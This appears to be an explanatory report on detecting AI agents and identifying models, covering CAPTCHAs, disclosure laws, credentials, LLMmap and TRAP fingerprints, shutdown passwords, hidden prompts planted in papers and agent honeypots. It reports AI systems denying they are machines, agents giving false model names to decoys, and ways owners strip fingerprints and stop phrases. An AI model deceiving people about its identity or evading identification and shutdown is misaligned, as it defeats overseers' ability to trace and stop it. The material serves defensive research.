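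Three of the paper's four authors work for a company called Proof of Human, which has an interest in the result. But they tested whether models trained to imitate people could still be told apart from them, and published figures unfavourable to a company that sells such tests. They compared ordinary frontier models with Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained on more than 10 million human choices. They also trained their own models, some to copy people's individual choices and others to match the behavioural patterns of a whole session. The table shows how often a classifier mistook the models for people on three of the tasks.

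| Model | Judged on known features | On other features of the same task | On a different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, no special training | 20% at most | – | – |
| Centaur | 44% | 43% | – |
| Trained on individual choices | 42% | 34% | 17% |
| Trained on whole-session patterns | 66% | 39% | 20% |

The largest model in the last row passed as human in 90.5 per cent of sessions on the known features. Even if every real person passed, the ratio would be only 1.1. In *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents*, Agrawal, one of the company's authors, accepts that the gap disappears when a model has full information about the features and the detector. He argues that the test remains robust as long as the model doesn't know how it will be judged.

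That makes the test's strength depend on a secret, unlike a digital signature, which still works when everyone knows the method. An attacker learns a little of the secret each time the service accepts or rejects a session. Rmus and colleagues suggest generating new tasks continuously, and the last column of the table supports this, since training on one task hardly carried over to another. But the service would need to record people doing each new task before it could use that task to recognise human behaviour. If those people were mostly young and healthy, the test could wrongly flag an older customer with a tremor. The 97 people in the study came from a single recruitment platform.

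Agrawal also argues, based on behaviour in psychological tasks, that frontier models are becoming more capable without becoming more like people. In writing, however, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5 was closer to people than GPT-4 had been. Nobody has had much commercial reason so far to make a model click on buses in the order a person would, but that could change quickly if enough services began to check.

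### Asking the visitor what it is

A much simpler approach is to ask. Stanford HAI's *The Shibboleth Rule for Artificial Agents* (2021) proposes requiring every autonomous AI system to identify itself as one whenever any person or machine asks. Unlike the biblical shibboleth, which guards used to catch people who wanted to hide, this one depends on the system identifying itself willingly.

Google Duplex made phone calls to book appointments and said "um" and "uh" as it spoke. When the New York Times tested it in 2019, Duplex claimed Irish heritage and denied being a robot.

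The proposal would require the system to produce a cryptographic token that marks it as artificial and identifies the product; a spoken "yes" would not be enough. If the system learns from its surroundings, the token would also carry a fingerprint of the system's ownership and training history, because two copies of the same product might come to behave differently. The clerk at the wholesaler could use the token to find out which of the firm's agents had placed an order.

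Several laws require part of this:

- A California law that took effect in July 2019 forbids using a bot to mislead people online in order to sell them something or influence their vote.
- A Utah law of 2024 requires businesses that use generative AI with consumers to say so when a consumer asks.
- Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know it is AI, unless this is obvious.

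The EU's rule is stronger than the Stanford one in that it applies even when nobody asks, but it lacks the Stanford rule's token requirement. All three rules put the duty on companies or other users of the technology, and a fraudster who runs a downloaded model will ignore them.

Declarations therefore identify the agents that make them but don't help a service find the others. Suppose 400 of the 500 agents among 10,000 visitors declare themselves and no person pretends to be a machine. The service has identified 400 agents without flagging any customers, which no ability test in this section could do. The other 9,600 visitors include 100 undeclared agents, about 1 per cent, and these are probably the ones the service most wanted to find.

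Whether a model admits to being an AI depends heavily on its instructions. Jones and Bergen told every language model in their games to convince the interrogator that it was human. Interrogators asked outright whether a witness was human in 19 per cent of games, yet they still judged GPT-4.5 to be the human in nearly three quarters of its games when it was given a persona. These results are a poor measure of compliance with a disclosure law, because deception was the point of the game and everyone knew that one witness was a machine. But they do show that a model's training can't be relied on to stop an operator from making it pose as a person.

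A fair test would ask finished products, running under their operators' actual instructions, whether they are AI systems, and would count true answers, false answers and evasions separately. Testing the bare model could give a reassuring result even though a product built on it might deny being an AI because its operator has told it to be "Sarah from accounts". As with stop orders, it is safer for the program around the model to answer, because then no character the model plays can change the reply.

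The Stanford HAI paper leaves several questions open. A crisis counselling service might help fewer callers if they knew they were talking to a machine. It is hard to classify a human agent who types a few words and lets a model turn them into polished paragraphs. People might also pretend to be bots to escape blame. A signature would stop them from forging a token, but they could still type their own messages into an account that has a genuine token.

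### Credentials for people

A service can ask people to prove that they are people instead of trying to detect machines. A personhood credential is a digital certificate that shows its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else about them. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), written by a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities, sets two requirements. An issuer must give each person no more than one credential, and it must be impossible to connect a holder's activity on different services, even if the services and the issuer pool their records.

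*Personhood Credentials* (2025) describes the three parties involved as the user, the issuer and the service provider. A typical exchange would run as follows:

1. The user proves to the issuer that she is a person who has no credential yet, for instance by appearing at an office with a document.
2. The issuer puts a credential on her phone.
3. When she joins a forum, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the forum she holds a valid credential without showing which one.
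4. The phone also sends a pseudonym that is always the same for that forum and different everywhere else.

If a user tries to open a second forum account with the same credential, the forum receives the same pseudonym and refuses. If the forum bans them for abuse, they can't return under another name. A shop that they join with the same credential receives a different pseudonym, so it can't tell that they also use the forum.

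According to Adler and colleagues, the design relies on AI systems being unable to pass as people offline or break modern cryptography. Getting better at conversation or at recognizing traffic lights in images doesn't help a system do either.

Allowing only one account per credential can't stop people from lending or selling their credentials to a machine, but it does limit the scale. Suppose a CAPTCHA farm has 100 workers who each solve 1,000 puzzles a day. They can open 100,000 accounts a day on a site protected only by puzzles. On a site with the one-account rule, the same workers can supply 100 accounts in total.

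Requiring a credential can shut out people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose 2 per cent of the 9,500 people in the earlier example can't get one because they have no papers, no suitable phone or no way to reach the office. A service that required a credential would turn away those 190 people. That is fewer than the 475 whom the ability test flagged, but someone who fails a puzzle may pass on the next attempt, whereas someone without a credential is refused by every service that requires one.

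How well these systems protect privacy depends on their design. Some scan the iris to make sure that nobody registers twice, but a person can't replace her iris as she could a leaked password. The cryptographer Ari Juels of Cornell University told Communications of the ACM that large collections of biometric data are vulnerable to compromise, and that a fingerprint scan sent remotely isn't guaranteed to be genuine. Migliardi warned that using one credential across many sites could gradually build up a behavioural fingerprint. Separate pseudonyms reduce this risk, but they can't hide a distinctive writing style or a delivery address that the user gives to two shops.

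An issuer would also have great power, since it could cut someone off from much of the internet by withdrawing their credential. Adler and colleagues favour several issuers, so that people can choose one they trust. But if five issuers each gave a credential to anyone who qualified, the 100 workers could hold 500 between them. The issuers could prevent this by comparing their records, but then they would be acting more like a single issuer.

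### Credentials for agents

Many websites block anything that looks automated, so honest agents benefit from proving what they are. *aCAPTCHA* (2026) cites a scheme for "signed agents" described by the internet company Cloudflare. The scheme uses Web Bot Auth, a draft standard under which an agent attaches a digital signature to each request. The site looks up the matching public key to verify the signature and learn whose agent sent the request.

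The site can then give that agent its own limits and complain to a named operator if something goes wrong. A missing signature doesn't show whether a visitor is a person or an agent, since people don't sign their requests and agents trying to avoid detection don't either. A signature also stays valid if the agent is following instructions planted by a stranger, or if a thief has copied its key. Signing also reduces privacy if each customer's agent has its own key, because any two shops could use the key to match their records of that customer. A key shared by all of a company's agents would avoid this, but would make it harder to stop just one of them.

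*aCAPTCHA* proposes a test that keeps people out by setting a language task with a time limit only an AI agent can meet. A made-up example is reading 20 pages and answering five questions about them within ten seconds. A service for agents could use this to check that a new arrival is a capable AI agent, without keys or an issuer. The paper reports only a preliminary evaluation.

Progress in AI weakens the CAPTCHA but helps this test, because faster models allow a shorter time limit. A person can't read 20 pages in ten seconds, but can still pass by handing the task to a model, just as a machine can hand a CAPTCHA to a person. The test is no use for finding agents that are trying to go unnoticed, because a machine can easily imitate a person by waiting a minute and getting two answers wrong.

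### From what a visitor can do to what it can prove

A test of ability has to be replaced whenever models learn to pass it, and somebody may train a model to copy any ability that people have. A credential's reliability depends instead on who has the key, how carefully the issuer checked the holder, and whether the holder has lent the credential to someone else. Any of these can go wrong, but the problems don't get worse each time a company releases a better model.

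A credential also does not prove that a person is typing. Juels makes this point about a system he helped design, which links accounts to existing documents such as a driving licence. The system makes users more accountable but does not show whether they or their AI systems are acting. As more people use AI agents for shopping and paperwork, a service may care more about who is responsible for an account than about whether a person is operating it.

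Kevin Gosschalk, who runs the verification company Arkose Labs, thinks services should look for bad behaviour rather than try to determine whether traffic is human. This works against a visitor that tries a thousand passwords, but less well against an agent whose orders look suspicious only when added together.

The wholesaler could combine the two approaches. It could let its agent sign small orders with the agent's own key, require an employee's key for large ones, and limit each day's total. When purchases tripled overnight, the limit would stop them, whoever had placed them. The log would show the clerk which key had signed each order, so she would know whether to shut down the agent or call a colleague.

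## Tests that tell one AI model from another

A signed order shows the wholesaler's clerk which agent placed it, but not which model chose the purchases. If a developer announces that one of its models has a dangerous fault, she has to find out whether her firm's agent or the chatbot on a supplier's website runs on that model. An official with a shutdown order also has to identify the model, because sending the order to the wrong company would cut off harmless customers and leave the dangerous model running. The possible responses also depend on which model it is, since a developer can close an account on a model it hosts, but the clerk can only block a downloaded copy.

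A model fingerprint is a pattern of answers that lets outsiders recognise a particular model. Fingerprints are useful because owners don't always reveal what they are running. *TRAP* (Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues, 2024) describes an unidentified model that an anonymous user published on Hugging Face in January 2024. The head of the AI company Mistral later confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) mentions Llama3-V, a 2024 model whose makers withdrew it after outsiders showed from its answers that it derived from somebody else's model.

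### Asking a model its name

Asking a model what it is, the most obvious test, is unreliable. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found that many models get their own name wrong. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered that it was GPT-4, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B named Google's DeepMind. Only one of the models tested gave its exact version. Developers often train models partly on text that other models wrote, and a model can pick up another model's name from that text.

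An operator can also change which name a model gives by adding a line of instructions. When Gubri and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo that it was Claude, made by Anthropic, it called itself Claude when asked.

A wrong name can still be a useful clue if a model gives it consistently. Phi-3-mini answers "GPT-4" while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly answers "Phi", so the mistake helps tell them apart. The tester compares a model's answer with other models' usual answers, whether or not it is true.

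### Eight questions and the nearest match

LLMmap identifies a model by asking it questions, which must draw different answers from different models but similar answers from the same model, whatever instructions its operator has added. Pasquini and colleagues started with about 50 candidate questions and kept the eight that worked best together. Useful approaches include asking who created the model, making a request that it should refuse (models word their refusals differently), asking whether climate change is real, and mixing several languages in one sentence.

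A program turns each question and its answer into a list of numbers. A small neural network combines the eight lists into one, which serves as the fingerprint, and the program looks for the stored fingerprint that points in the most similar direction. With only two numbers per fingerprint, an unknown model at (3, 4) would compare with two known ones as follows:

- Model A at (4, 3): (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96
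- Model B at (0, 5): (3 × 0 + 4 × 5) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.80

The program would name model A. Pasquini and colleagues tested the method on 42 model versions, using operator instructions and settings that had not appeared in training.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Classifier trained on all 42 models | 95.3% |
| Nearest stored fingerprint, model used in training | 91% |
| Nearest stored fingerprint, model left out of training | 81% |

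The classifier reached 90 per cent with only three questions. The last row is closer to everyday use because developers keep releasing models, and a tester would rather add a fingerprint for each new one than retrain the network.

A test that picks the nearest match from a list of known models will return one even if the true model isn't on the list. Pasquini and colleagues therefore added a check for unknown models, which was right a little over 82 per cent of the time.

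Close relatives are harder to tell apart. LLMmap did worst on Llama 3 70B, with about 85 per cent accuracy, mostly because it confused the model with a version that another company had trained further. An official may want to stop such relatives too, since a dangerous fault can survive further training. But LLMmap is far worse at tracing a modified copy to its original than at recognising a known version. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reports that, for 22 suspect models, LLMmap ranked the right original first for only five and in the top three for 11.

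### A question that only one model answers as expected

A developer that suspects a service of using its model only needs to find out whether it is right. Gubri and colleagues first tried asking models for a random string of four digits. Three models always wrote "1234", so that answer could not distinguish between them. Llama-2-13B always wrote "4529" under its default instructions, but it wrote other numbers when given different instructions.

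TRAP replaces these accidental habits with a chosen one. The developer picks a number and adds a short string of text to the question. A search program with access to the model's weights then changes the string over up to 1,500 rounds to make that number more likely. The final string looks like gibberish, but it leads that model to give the chosen number, while other models give different numbers.

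The string must not contain the number in disguise. When the search was free to use digits and number words, other models gave the chosen number in 3.8 per cent of tries, compared with about 0.1 per cent when the program filtered out such hints. The length of the number matters too, as the results for Llama-2-7B show:

| Digits in the chosen number | Llama-2-7B gives it | Another model gives it |
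|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.3% | 0.83% |
| 4 | 95.2% | 0.20% |
| 5 | 76.8% | 0.001% |

The developer can write these questions after releasing the model, because the model doesn't change, but an outsider would need the weights to write them. Some operator instructions also made the model give the chosen answer much less reliably.

### Fingerprints that a developer trains in

A developer can also prepare for such tests before release by training the model to give fixed answers to secret questions. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) pair an ordinary-looking phrase, the key, with a one-word response. They look for a response that is sensible but uncommon, because other models will also give an obvious one, and training the model to give a random word distorts the model.

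An invented example of a key is "On my toast I like to spread". The untrained model might continue with butter (50 per cent), jam (20), honey (12), marmalade (5), cheese (3) or avocado (2). The program skips the most likely words, in order, until their probabilities add up to at least 80 per cent, which removes butter, jam and honey. It then picks one of the next three at random, perhaps "cheese", and the developer trains the model to give that answer. To protect the model's other abilities, the developer mixes ordinary text into the training data and pulls the weights back towards their original values at each step.

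Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 such pairs, or fingerprints, into a model with 8 billion parameters without much loss on standard benchmarks. An earlier design, which paired natural questions with random answers, noticeably damaged the model after 256. They then trained the model further on a public set of instructions, as a customer might. Of 1,024 fingerprints, 77 per cent survived this training, compared with 9 per cent for the earlier design. When they started with 8,192, more than 60 per cent survived.

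A developer needs many keys because it has to assume that each one works only once. The owner of a suspect service sees the question used as a key and can block it next time.

A developer can also identify who leaked a model by putting a different set of fingerprints in each customer's copy. If the developer makes 1,000 fingerprints and puts a random quarter of them into each copy, a leaked copy will respond to about 250 keys. All of these will be on the leaker's list, but only about 62 will be on any other customer's. Customers who pooled their copies could compare them and hide the differences. But in simulations with 2,048 copies, three colluding customers and more than 2,048 fingerprints, the method nearly always identified at least one of the three.

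These survival rates apply when the model's owner isn't trying to remove the fingerprint. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery and colleagues tested ten fingerprinting schemes against a hostile owner who had the weights and knew the general method but not the secret pairs. Every fingerprint question failed for eight of the schemes, including Nasery's own, and 94 and 65 per cent failed for the other two. The altered models remained useful. An implanted fingerprint can catch a careless copier or clear up an honest mistake, but a developer can't count on it against a determined thief.

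### What ten matches prove

As with the tests for AI visitors, a single match is weak evidence when the target is rare. If ten of 10,000 services run a leaked model, a TRAP question with four digits would flag nine or ten of them, along with about 20 services that don't run it. Asking more questions reduces the number of false matches. If a different model has a 0.1 probability of giving the expected answer to each of ten independent questions, the probability that it gives all ten is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

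That figure holds only if the answers are independent of one another. Ten questions about breakfast may all test the same habit. If an innocent model has a 10 per cent chance of giving the first expected answer and, after each match, an 80 per cent chance of giving the next, the chance of ten matches is 0.1 × 0.8⁹, or about one in 75. Shared training can also make false matches more likely. If one innocent model in a thousand learned all the expected answers from text that the suspect model wrote, the chance of a false match is at least one in a thousand, however many questions the tester adds.

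The random choice in Nasery's method removes much of this problem. If the developer secretly picks each response at random from ten plausible words, an unrelated model has at most a 0.1 probability of matching it, whatever words that model tends to produce. The picks are independent of one another even if the model's answers are correlated. This protection does not extend to models that inherited the responses from the fingerprinted one.

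Nasery and colleagues also give a limit on false matches for a developer that doesn't insist on a perfect score. With M fingerprints, each response picked from k words, and a claim only when more than m match:

false-match rate ≤ exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/k)²)

With k = 3, the value mostly used, requiring more than 6 of 10 fingerprints to match guarantees only that the false-positive rate is below about 24 per cent. Requiring more than 60 of 100, the same share, lowers that limit to about one in 1.5 million. Testing more fingerprints matters because further training erases some of them, and a developer that demanded a perfect score would miss most modified copies.

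### A trained-in phrase that stops the model

A model could also be trained to shut down safely when it receives a password. Williams, Subramani and Ward propose this in *Password-Activated Shutdown Protocols for Misaligned Frontier Agents* for emergencies in which an agent has got round other controls. The password would be both a shibboleth and a kill switch, since only models with the right training would respond to it, and they would respond by stopping. In principle, an operator could put the password somewhere a copy would read it and halt that copy without identifying it, locating it or controlling its machine.

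If the phrase leaks, anyone can use it. A newspaper that printed it would halt every agent that read the article. The developer can't cancel the phrase the way a firm can cancel a lost signing key. It stays in the model's weights until the developer trains a new version, and old copies still respond to it. The phrase can also leak from a log after proper use. Giving each copy a different phrase would limit the damage, but the operator would then have to know which copy she was dealing with.

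Changes to the weights cause the opposite failure, in which a stop phrase no longer works. If ordinary retraining erased stop phrases as often as it erased Nasery's 1,024 fingerprints, one phrase would fail in nearly a quarter of modified copies. If three phrases failed independently, all three would fail in about 1.2 per cent of copies (0.23³). These are only rough estimates, because stopping safely is a longer and more complicated response than saying one word. Someone who wants an unstoppable agent would try to remove all three phrases, and the tests with hostile owners suggest that they would often succeed. A stop phrase is therefore most useful when the copy's owner never thought of tampering with it.

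### Instructions hidden in a document

A tester who can't question a model directly can leave an instruction where the model will read it. For instance, a conference that forbids machine-written peer reviews can hide text in the papers it sends out. Human readers don't notice the text, but a reviewer who uploads the file passes it to the model. In *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025), the hidden text leads the model to begin its review with a chosen phrase such as "Following Baker et al.", with a randomly drawn surname. One version of the hidden text looks like nonsense and is found with the same kind of search as TRAP's strings.

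The random surname keeps false alarms rare. Suppose the conference draws each name from a list of 1,000, and one honest reviewer in 100 happens to open with a citation in that form. Among 10,000 honest reviews, the conference should then expect 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.1 false matches. A detector that looks for a machine-like style has no similar guarantee, because honest people may write in that style.

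A match still doesn't show how much of the review the model wrote. A reviewer may have written her own comments and asked a model to polish them with the paper attached. A blind reviewer whose screen reader reads the hidden text aloud might include the citation in good faith. A missing phrase is even weaker evidence that no model was used, since a reviewer can delete the phrase and a model can ignore the instruction, as some models ignored planted stop orders.

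### Decoy servers

Security researchers have long used honeypots, decoy servers that look valuable and badly protected, to study attackers. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) adds hidden prompts to such servers to detect autonomous AI agents. The prompts are written for language models, so a visitor that follows them is probably an AI agent.

By 2026 many agents recognised hidden instructions that asked them to report which model they were. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) planted a well-known form of this instruction. In 30 attacks by agents based on five models, no agent gave its true name, and the agents described the text as an attempt to manipulate them. They still sent 27 reports, either empty or with a false name, so the instruction could show that a visitor was probably a machine, but not which model it was based on.

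Pasquini and colleagues designed decoys in which an AI agent must identify its model to complete its task. One decoy imitates a server that holds access keys for electricity substations. To get a key, the agent must enter its model's name in a field and write several short documents, such as a log entry and a plan for undoing the change. On the same task, the agent entered the true name in 14 of 15 runs.

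Agents often tried other names before their own. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the names of six older models, all of which the server refused, before giving its own. Across three decoys, the first name an agent gave was correct in 76 per cent of runs. The first name that was neither a placeholder nor a retired model's was correct in 89 per cent.

If an agent gives no usable name, the decoy compares the agent's writing with stored samples by counting short sequences of letters. The test covered fifteen models, so guessing would have been right 7 per cent of the time. Writing alone identified the right model in 45 per cent of runs on one decoy and 54 per cent on another. Using names and writing together raised accuracy to 90 to 92 per cent, even for tasks and harnesses that were missing from the stored samples.

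In a separate test, Pasquini and colleagues told agents based on six models to give a false name:

| Evidence used | No instruction to lie | Told to give a false name |
|---|---|---|
| Declared name | 95% correct | 8% correct |
| Writing | 81% correct | 77% correct |

The writing scores are higher here partly because the test used fewer models and a single task. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that the decoy accept a declared name only if it has writing samples for that model, and otherwise identify the model by its writing. This raised accuracy against agents that gave false names from 8 to 79 per cent. But all the false names belonged to models without stored samples, so an agent that falsely gave the name of a model with samples would still have been accepted. A stricter rule would check every declared name against the writing, but it would also reject some true names.

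Tests can also help identify the harness a model runs in. One decoy displays three passwords and tokens. Some harnesses partly mask such secrets before the model reads them, so the form in which the visitor sends a secret back narrows down which harness it is using. The decoy also leaves a request unanswered for 150 seconds and records when the visitor stops waiting. Signs like these correctly identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92 per cent of runs. The same masking could interfere with a stop phrase that a model has been trained to recognise, because a harness that misclassified the phrase as a password might blank out its middle before the model read it.

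Only AI agents took part, so these percentages don't measure how often the test would mistake a person for an AI. A human intruder who filled in the forms would also have a nearest match among the stored samples. Such mistakes matter less on a decoy than on a login page, because customers have no reason to visit a decoy.

### When the owner or the system knows about the test

Most of these tests rely on text the model writes, which its operator can change before anyone else sees it. When Pasquini and colleagues simulated an operator who altered only two kinds of answer, LLMmap's accuracy fell by more than half, but it recovered when the tester switched to other kinds of question. Randomly chosen everyday requests also identified models well, though the tester needed more of them. An operator who wanted to hide every clue would therefore have to alter the ordinary answers customers want.

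An owner could also use one model to answer suspected test questions and another to do the work. A system that recognised a test might similarly change its own behaviour. The agents that lied about their names kept most of their writing habits, but nobody had told them to disguise their style.

Many matches on secret fingerprints are therefore strong evidence that a model is present, but a failure to match is only weak evidence of its absence. An official could reasonably use a match to demand a company's records. To confirm that the company had withdrawn a model, she would do better to inspect its servers and compare any weight files there directly with the developer's copy.

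A match identifies the model but not the person using it, and thousands of customers may use the same model. If a decoy detects a model hosted by the model's developer, the defender can send the developer the exact times of the requests. The developer can then look for the account that was active at those times and close only that one.
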